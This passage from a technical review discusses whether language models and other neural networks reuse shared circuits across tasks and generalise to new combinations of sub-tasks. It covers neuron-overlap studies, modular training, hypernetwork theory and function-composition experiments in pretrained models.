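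A cleaner test varies the content and the computation separately. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) did this with five models of roughly 2 to 8 billion weights. The models calculated expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3, did the same kind of calculation with expressions written in words, or spelled out an expression without calculating it. They used similar circuits for the two calculation tasks despite the different vocabularies. They used a different circuit for spelling out, even though the input looked the same as in the first task.

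Kisako and colleagues also compared a task about which part of an expression to calculate first with a task about the structure of short sentences. Arithmetic and language still had largely separate circuits. The required operation therefore influences which parts a model uses, at least in arithmetic.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found a less complete form of reuse. They gave 13 models additions and subtractions with two- and three-digit numbers, written in digits or in words, and compared the top 1% of neurons for each format.

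| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the neurons for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 6.9% |

Models that used more of the same neurons for digits and English words were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. Models were also more likely to answer a given problem in words correctly when they used the neurons for digits. When they barely used these neurons, the answer was almost always wrong.

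Kisako and colleagues found more consistent sharing, perhaps because their examples used smaller numbers or because they compared connections instead of neurons. De Varda and colleagues point out that using the same neurons does not prove that a model is doing the same computation. Still, their result updates the double-addition experiment by showing that current models partly reuse the same parts for sums when the format changes, and tend to fail when they don't reuse them.

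### Shared parts that the comparison can miss

A cutoff of 0.1% could make a model look more divided than it is if each task depends on a few specialised neurons and many shared ones that score slightly lower. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with other cutoffs. They ran these ablations in only one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the losses below weight the four domains equally. The chance column shows the expected overlap between two random sets of neurons, which is p/(2 − p) if each set contains a fraction p of all neurons.

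| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Chance overlap | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

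With the 5% cutoff, the important neurons for tasks in different domains overlap nearly as much as those for tasks in the same domain. Han and colleagues note that very large sets drawn from the same pool of neurons are bound to overlap, but chance would account for only about a quarter of the 10.2% overlap. Random sets are an imperfect comparison, because the important neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the middle and later layers. Most plausibly, the strongest neurons are specific to one domain and many weaker ones are shared by several domains.

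The wider ablation is still selective, since it lowers accuracy 2.6 times as much within domains as across them, but the loss of 16.6 points in other domains is substantial. Ablating random sets of neurons of the same size would show how much of this loss is general damage from disturbing one neuron in twenty.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports something similar within a single domain. The neurons for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems overlapped most among a small core of top-ranked neurons, and less as the researchers included lower-ranked ones. This may be why overlap within domains dips at the 1% cutoff in Han and colleagues' results.

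Attribution patching detects only differences, so changing the cutoff cannot reveal every shared part. A neuron that is equally active for "key" and "keys" scores zero at any cutoff, even if the model needs it for both, and the main ablation would not affect it either. Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token, so they did not count neurons that process the earlier part of the prompt. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding a core that supports every answer, though it works well for finding what distinguishes one answer from another.

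The analysis also left out attention heads, where most of the sharing may happen. Merullo and colleagues found shared parts among the heads, and other researchers showed that function-vector heads serve many tasks. A model may use common heads to move information and specialised neurons to process it. However, the circuits studied by Hanna and colleagues and by Kisako and colleagues included attention heads, and those for different kinds of task still had little in common. Some heads are clearly general, but the proportion is uncertain.

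A shared core with specialised parts fits these results best of the three outcomes described at the start. The replacement test is still missing, because Han and colleagues changed the activity of a task's neurons but did not replace one task representation with another and track which neurons the model then used. A neuron used in both arithmetic and logic might do the same work in both or different work in each.

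### Wiring without clear divisions

If a model has specialised parts, one might expect to see them in its weights. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, looked for them by dividing the inputs and outputs of a layer into groups and measuring how much of the total squared weight stayed within a group:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

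With two equal groups, a random division scores 0.5 and complete separation scores 1. The best division the paper reports for an ordinary image classifier scored about 0.6, and the results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, were similar. The paper describes the clusters as "highly enmeshed".

Golechha and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded high values of C. With this term, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly while every component split completely into separate groups. The model therefore didn't need connections between groups, at least for that task, but nothing in ordinary training discouraged them.

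These findings are compatible with those of Han and colleagues. The clustering score counts every weight in a layer, whereas attribution patching picks out the few neurons that most affect particular answers. Two domains can depend on different groups of neurons even if most weights connect the two groups. Clustering neurons would also miss modules that lie along directions in a layer's activity other than single neurons, like those that Saha and colleagues found in tanh networks.

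### Why next-token prediction might separate domains

Han and colleagues propose that language models specialise because one prediction can require several kinds of reasoning at once. To predict a word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to eliminate suspects, infer a motive, judge whether a bullet could have come through a window, and keep the sentence grammatical. Biologists sometimes attribute specialisation in the brain to the energy that active neurons use, but the language-modeling loss doesn't penalise energy use.

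If social and physical reasoning used the same neurons, their signals might mix during processing, and a training update that improved social reasoning might damage physical reasoning. Separate groups of neurons would reduce both problems.

This explanation depends on several demands occurring together, whereas the one for modularly varying goals depends on one demand replacing another. The objection that shuffled training data average over tasks therefore doesn't apply. But different computations can avoid mixing their signals by using separate directions of activity within the same neurons, so they don't need separate neurons. Shuffling also weakens the argument about learning, because each batch contains many kinds of text and can correct damage from earlier updates. Han and colleagues did not train models with and without these overlapping demands, so the proposal is untested. They also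 studied six instruction-tuned models, although they cite evidence that instruction tuning preserves most of the circuits from pretraining.

Networks may instead develop separate parts because sharing is hard to learn, as Csordás and colleagues' routing explanation suggests. If separation prevents interference, models with more separate parts should perform better, other things being equal, but if it results from a failure to route information, they should perform worse wherever two tasks need the same computation. Results on sums written in words fit the routing explanation, since models were less accurate on these sums when they used different neurons from those they used for digits. It is still unknown whether separation helps between domains such as physical and social reasoning, which may have little computation to share.

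## New combinations of familiar sub-tasks

If training on tasks that share sub-problems produces reusable parts, a network should also handle combinations of those parts that never occurred in training, an ability called *compositional generalisation*. This prediction follows from the argument from varied goals, and researchers can test it by observing the network's behaviour, without tracing circuits.

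Suppose sub-function A adds 1 to a number, B adds 2 and C adds 5. Each task applies two of them, and a cue names the pair. A network trains on AB, which adds 3, and BC, which adds 7, and is then tested on AC, which should add 6. A network that has learned A, B and C can add 1 and then 5, but one that has stored "add 3" and "add 7" as unrelated facts has no basis for answering.

The result on AC doesn't prove whether a network has a separate module for each sub-function. A network with such modules can still fail. If its modules add 0 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, they fit both training tasks perfectly but give the wrong answer on AC. (One more training task, such as applying A twice and B once, would rule these values out.) A network can also succeed without using modules for A or C. If the prompt contains worked examples of AC, such as 10 → 16 and 3 → 9, the network can compute the difference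 of 6 directly. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which networks generalise, and only one of them involves reusing a function. The others depend on how much of the task space the training data cover, or on algebraic properties of the problem.

It therefore helps to keep three claims apart:

1. The architecture can represent a modular solution, meaning that some setting of its weights computes the sub-functions separately and combines them. A mathematical construction can prove this.
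2. Training finds such a solution. To check this, researchers have to look inside the trained network.
3. The network behaves on new combinations as if training had found one. Held-out combinations are enough to check this.

### When the training tasks pin down the modules

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, worked out when a network can recover hidden modules from examples of their combinations. Their data came from a "teacher" network with M modules, each of which is a matrix of weights Θ_m. A task is a list of numbers z that sets how much of each module to use. For an input x, the teacher's output is

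$$y=a^{\top}\psi\big(W(z)\,x\big),\qquad W(z)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}z_m\Theta_m$$

where ψ is a nonlinear function applied to each hidden neuron, and the output weights a are the same for every task. With six modules and z = (0.6, 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0), for example, the task is a mixture of the first two modules. A network that generates another network's weights, as this one does, is a *hypernetwork*.

The student was also a hypernetwork, but it started with random modules and never received z. For each task, gradient descent fitted a new code to the examples, while slower updates improved the modules. On a new combination, only the code could change, so the student could succeed only if some mixture of its existing modules reproduced the task.

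Schug and colleagues proved that a student with zero loss on the training tasks also has zero loss on every other mixture, given some technical assumptions and three main conditions:

- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The training tasks link all the modules together. AB and BC link A to C through B, but AB and CD leave two separate groups.
- The student has the same number of modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

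The training pairs must link all the modules, directly or through other modules. If there are six modules and the student trains only on the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6, it sees every module but can still fail on 1–6, because the order of its hidden neurons is arbitrary. For example, suppose there are two hidden neurons with equal output weights. Module 1 gives them input weights of 1 and 2, and module 6 gives them 10 and 20, so the correct sum is 11 and 22. If the student has learned modules 4 to 6 with the neurons swapped, it adds 1 to 20 and 2 to 10, and gets 21 and 12. This mismatch causes no error in training, because modules from the two groups never occur together. Adding the pair 3–4 forces the same neuron order on all six modules.

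Given unlimited examples of each task, training on three randomly chosen mixtures of each linked pair is enough for the student to reproduce any mixture of any number of modules. For six modules, that comes to 15 training tasks. However, the theorem allows the student's modules to be linear mixtures of the teacher's rather than one-for-one matches. A student could store A + B and A − B and obtain A as half their sum. It would generalise perfectly, but removing either stored module would damage both A and B.

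For the main experiments, the teacher generated several layers of weights and the researchers held out a quarter of the combinations. They compared hypernetworks with two standard methods that have no built-in modules. ANIL learns features that all tasks share and refits only the last layer for each task, while MAML learns a set of starting weights and adjusts them for each task. These are the results with eight modules and at most two per training task:

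| Architecture | Training combinations | Held-out combinations | New tasks with up to eight modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear hypernetwork | 97% | 96% | 33% |
| Linear hypernetwork | 90% | 87% | 61% |
| ANIL | 60% | 60% | 59% |
| MAML | 61% | 61% | 58% |

The hypernetworks did far better than ANIL and MAML on new combinations. But ANIL and MAML did just as badly on the training combinations, so their low scores came from not learning the tasks well, rather than from recombination in particular. With four modules, however, MAML falls from 68% on training combinations to 55% on held-out ones. The last column shows a limit of the hypernetworks, which had adapted to the number of modules per task as well as to the modules themselves.

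When each training task used only one module, so that nothing linked the modules, the hypernetworks' held-out accuracy dropped to about 27%, as the theory predicts. Too much capacity can also hurt, because a student with more modules than training tasks can fit each task with its own module without learning anything the tasks share. In experiments with a fixed list of tasks, the student recovered the teacher's modules noticeably less well once it had more than twice as many modules and eight times as many hidden neurons as the teacher. Extra capacity did no harm when the mixtures varied continuously.

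The proof applies to students that have already reached zero loss. Schug and colleagues note that they cannot guarantee gradient descent will reach it. They also note that even modular architectures often learn non-modular solutions.

### Ordinary transformers and a forced bottleneck

A language model has no built-in list of modules and cannot run gradient descent on a prompt. Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues therefore gave similar tasks to small transformers, which had to infer each task from examples in the context (*When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, 2024). Each task combined two of six modules. The transformers trained on 12 of the 15 possible pairs, with pairs 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6 held out.

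One model was an ordinary two-layer transformer that predicted the answer to the query directly. The other had a bottleneck between inferring the task and carrying it out. Its transformer reduced the examples to a code of six numbers, a hypernetwork turned the code into the weights of a small network, and that network processed the query. The researchers trained the whole system only on the error of its final answer, so nothing specified what the six numbers should mean.

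The ordinary transformer learned the training pairs fairly well but failed on the held-out ones, while the model with the bottleneck succeeded on both. Kobayashi and colleagues chose each model's depth, width and other settings by its score on held-out pairs, so tuning for familiar tasks doesn't explain the ordinary transformer's failure.

The transformer didn't seem to fail at task inference either. A linear readout fitted only on training pairs could recover the true code z from its residual stream even when the pair was new, but the network did not use this information to answer correctly. Kobayashi and colleagues also explicitly construct a transformer that does what the hypernetwork does. The architecture could therefore represent the modular solution, but in this experiment training didn't find it and the behaviour didn't generalise.

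A control experiment used tasks whose weights were unrelated to the six modules. The ordinary transformer still did modestly well, but the bottleneck model failed completely. This suggests that the ordinary transformer had learned a partly generic way to fit a function to examples, while the bottleneck model had specialised in mixtures of the six modules.

In another control, both models trained on just six pairs, which formed either a ring linking all six modules or two separate triangles. The bottleneck model did much worse on new pairs when the modules were separated, as Schug and colleagues' theory would suggest. The ordinary transformer's score hardly changed, but that is weak evidence about what it had learned, because it was already failing on new pairs.

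### Why a similar bottleneck brought no benefit elsewhere

Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, came to a less favourable conclusion about bottlenecks. They compared an ordinary eight-layer transformer with a model in two halves that had the same total number of weights. The first half compressed the examples into a fixed-size vector. The second half, either another transformer or a simple feedforward network, received only this vector and the query.

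The tasks included regression, classification and three kinds of problem with recombinable parts. One was a symbolic version of Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion puzzles in IQ tests. Another used real data on the activity of 5,000 genes in cells where biologists had targeted one or two genes, and the researchers held out new pairs of genes for testing. In the third, Alchemy, potions transform stones according to hidden rules. Each Alchemy world combines one of 109 graphs of possible transformations, one of 48 potion maps and one of 32 stone maps, which gives 167,424 worlds. The researchers trained on 67,424 of them and kept the rest for testing.

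Outside the training distribution, the bottleneck brought no significant benefit on any type of task. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Kobayashi and colleagues | Mittal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What was new in the test | Pairs of familiar modules | Queries from a range three times as wide (regression, classification), or new combinations of familiar parts |
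| What produced the answer after the bottleneck | A hypernetwork that mixes learned modules, as the data generator does | A general-purpose transformer or feedforward network |
| Ordinary transformer on the test | Failed | Failed at regression, did fairly well on the rest |
| Model with the bottleneck on the test | Succeeded | About the same as the ordinary transformer |

Mittal and colleagues' ordinary transformers already handled new combinations fairly well, which left little room for the bottleneck to improve on them. The training data also covered a large share of the possible combinations, about 40% in Alchemy. The regression test instead used familiar kinds of tasks with queries further out than any in training.

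What happens after the bottleneck matters more. Mittal and colleagues found that the compressed vector usually did contain the right description of the task, and explicitly training the model to put it there barely helped. Replacing the second half of the model with the true rule for turning a task and a query into an answer helped more. In linear regression, that rule multiplies the inferred weights by the query, whereas a network has to learn multiplication from examples and may get it right only within the training range. With the true rule, the models solved most of the tasks they had previously failed. Nonlinear regression was the exception, probably because its task description consists of all the weights of a 64-neuron network, which are hard to infer from examples.

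The hypernetwork in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment supplied part of such a rule. It fixed the form of the computation, which was to mix some modules and apply the result to the query. Training had to find the modules. Both studies are consistent with the view that separating inference from execution isn't enough unless the execution step also has the right structure. A direct test would require trying a general-purpose second half on the six-module tasks, which neither study did.

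Qian and colleagues trained networks on functions of the form χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]. Networks with a built-in separate channel for each input generalised far outside the training range. When the target was a Gaussian, each channel learned a quadratic function of its input, which is the correct component.

The bottleneck made Mittal and colleagues' models easier to interpret. In Alchemy, when the researchers changed the part of the vector that recorded one hidden rule, the model's answers changed to fit the new rule. A similar search in the ordinary transformer found no activations that worked this way, although the two models were about equally accurate on new worlds. Models that do equally well on new combinations can therefore be organised quite differently inside, or at least one model's organisation can be much harder to find.

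### How much of the task space training covers

Three members of Kobayashi and colleagues' team, Redhardt, Akram and Schug, later found that standard networks do generalise to new combinations as the data and the model grow, provided the training tasks cover enough of the task space (*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, 2025). This qualifies the 2024 failure, which came from two-layer transformers and 12 pairs of modules. It also makes the earlier warning about excess capacity look less general, although the amount of data grew along with the models.

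Redhardt and colleagues could linearly decode the components of the task from the hidden activations of networks that generalised. This was also possible in the 2024 transformer that failed to generalise, so linear decodability seems to accompany generalisation but not guarantee it.

More data of the same kind may not be enough for a model to handle new combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data separately from the number of combinations it contained. Their image models' generalisation depended on the variety of concepts and combinations, not on the number of images. Greater variety led the models to represent an image as a sum of parts, one for each concept, and the paper proves that such a representation allows perfect generalisation from a few combinations. The pretrained image models DINO and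 CLIP did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

The gap between an ordinary transformer and a hypernetwork may also be smaller than the 2024 comparison implies. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, point out that attention with several heads already has the form of one. When a position reads from an earlier position with activation x, the heads together contribute

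$$\Big(\sum_{h}\alpha_h\,V_h\Big)x$$

where α_h is the weight that head h gives to the earlier position, and V_h is the fixed matrix that this head applies to what it reads. This is the formula for mixing modules again, with the attention weights as the code. Ordinary transformers can therefore represent at least some modular solutions without an added bottleneck, though whether training makes use of this depends on the data.

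Having to learn from context may itself help models recombine familiar sub-tasks. *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports that models became better at new combinations when they had to learn each mapping from examples in the context, and that more of these problems helped more. The effect depended on preventing the model from memorising the answers. This is some of the most direct support for the idea that varied tasks favour reusable mechanisms, and it fits the finding that small transformers switch from stored tasks to a general method as the number of tasks grows.

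In most of the experiments with hidden modules, the network added modules together. Language tasks more often apply functions in sequence, such as translating a sentence and then summarising the translation. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that composing functions this way is considerably harder for transformers than taking weighted sums or products of them, because the inner function changes the range of inputs that the outer function receives.

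How well a model applies functions in sequence depends heavily on its training data. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), a transformer that had seen very few compositions of functions on strings could perform exponentially many new ones. But if the functions always appeared in a fixed order in the training data, the transformer did not learn to apply them in other orders. It also did much better when it could write out the intermediate results.

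*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) reports less flexible behavior. The researchers trained transformers on invented facts and on statements that chain two facts together, much as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" give the birth year of Barack's wife. They never used 5% of the facts in the chained statements. After very long training, the network could chain together new pairs of facts if it had seen those facts in other chains, but not if it had only seen them alone. A plausible reason is that layers don't share weights, so a fact stored only in the early layers isn't available to the later layers that look up the second fact.

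### Composition in pretrained language models

Nobody chooses which combinations go into a pretrained model's training data, but researchers can still test whether a model that performs two steps correctly can also perform them together. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested this on 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)). In one, the input is a book title, f gives the author, and g gives the author's year of birth. In another, f adds 100 to a number and g doubles the result. Each prompt contained ten examples of the task and a query.

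They measured the *compositionality gap*, which is the share of cases in which a model gets the combined task wrong despite getting each step right on its own. On four representative tasks, with 100 queries each, the gap was as follows:

| Models compared | Gap for the first | Gap for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion weights | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion weights | 74% | 49% |
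| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as today's limits. Larger models had smaller gaps, but the gains diminished with size, and the Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights did no better than the one with 70 billion. The reasoning models could write out intermediate steps before answering, which turns one hard prediction into several easier ones. It isn't clear how much of o4-mini's advantage came from writing out these steps, since the model is proprietary and could also use external tools.

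Part of the gap probably comes from failing to infer which two steps to combine, because the prompt doesn't specify f and g. A model that sees only parks paired with capital cities has to infer that the park's country links them. When the prompt included an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 with 70 billion weights came much closer to closing it.

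To see how the models arrived at correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick translated the activations at each layer into words and looked for the intermediate result f(x). They scored its presence as one divided by its rank, so the most prominent word scores 1 and the tenth scores 0.1. Their main analysis used the Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights. When the task was to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym usually appeared before the Spanish answer. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without a detectable trace of the director.

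Most cases were clearly of one kind or the other, with 82% of the scores either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The model's route had little to do with its accuracy, as differences in the presence of the intermediate result accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. The model tended to go directly from input to answer when adding one fixed vector to its representation of the input led close to its representation of the answer, and this predicted the route much better than accuracy did. Current tools may miss an intermediate result that the model stores in another form, so the direct route could be less common than it appears.

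A replacement experiment gives better evidence of reuse. The researchers took an activation from a prompt asking for the German translation of one word's antonym and inserted it into a prompt asking for the Spanish translation of another word's antonym. This raised the probability of the correct Spanish answer for the *first* word. The model had therefore computed an antonym in one task and used it in another, as a network with separate parts for A, B and C would. The German answer also became more likely, so the activation probably carried some information about the original task as well as the antonym. The effect was weaker when no intermediate result was visible.

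Khandelwal and Pavlick expect models that take the step-by-step route to generalise better to new combinations, but they did not test this. Ordinary text may state some of the combined answers outright, and a model that has memorised them doesn't need to combine anything. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) sets out a theory of when training a reasoning model can identify reusable skills and the mechanisms that route information between them, and, separately, when the model can recombine them correctly. Its conditions for identification are sufficient, so a model that fails to meet them might still learn reusable skills. OLMo 2's training data are public, so researchers could at least search them for the combined answers and repeat the comparison on those that never appear.
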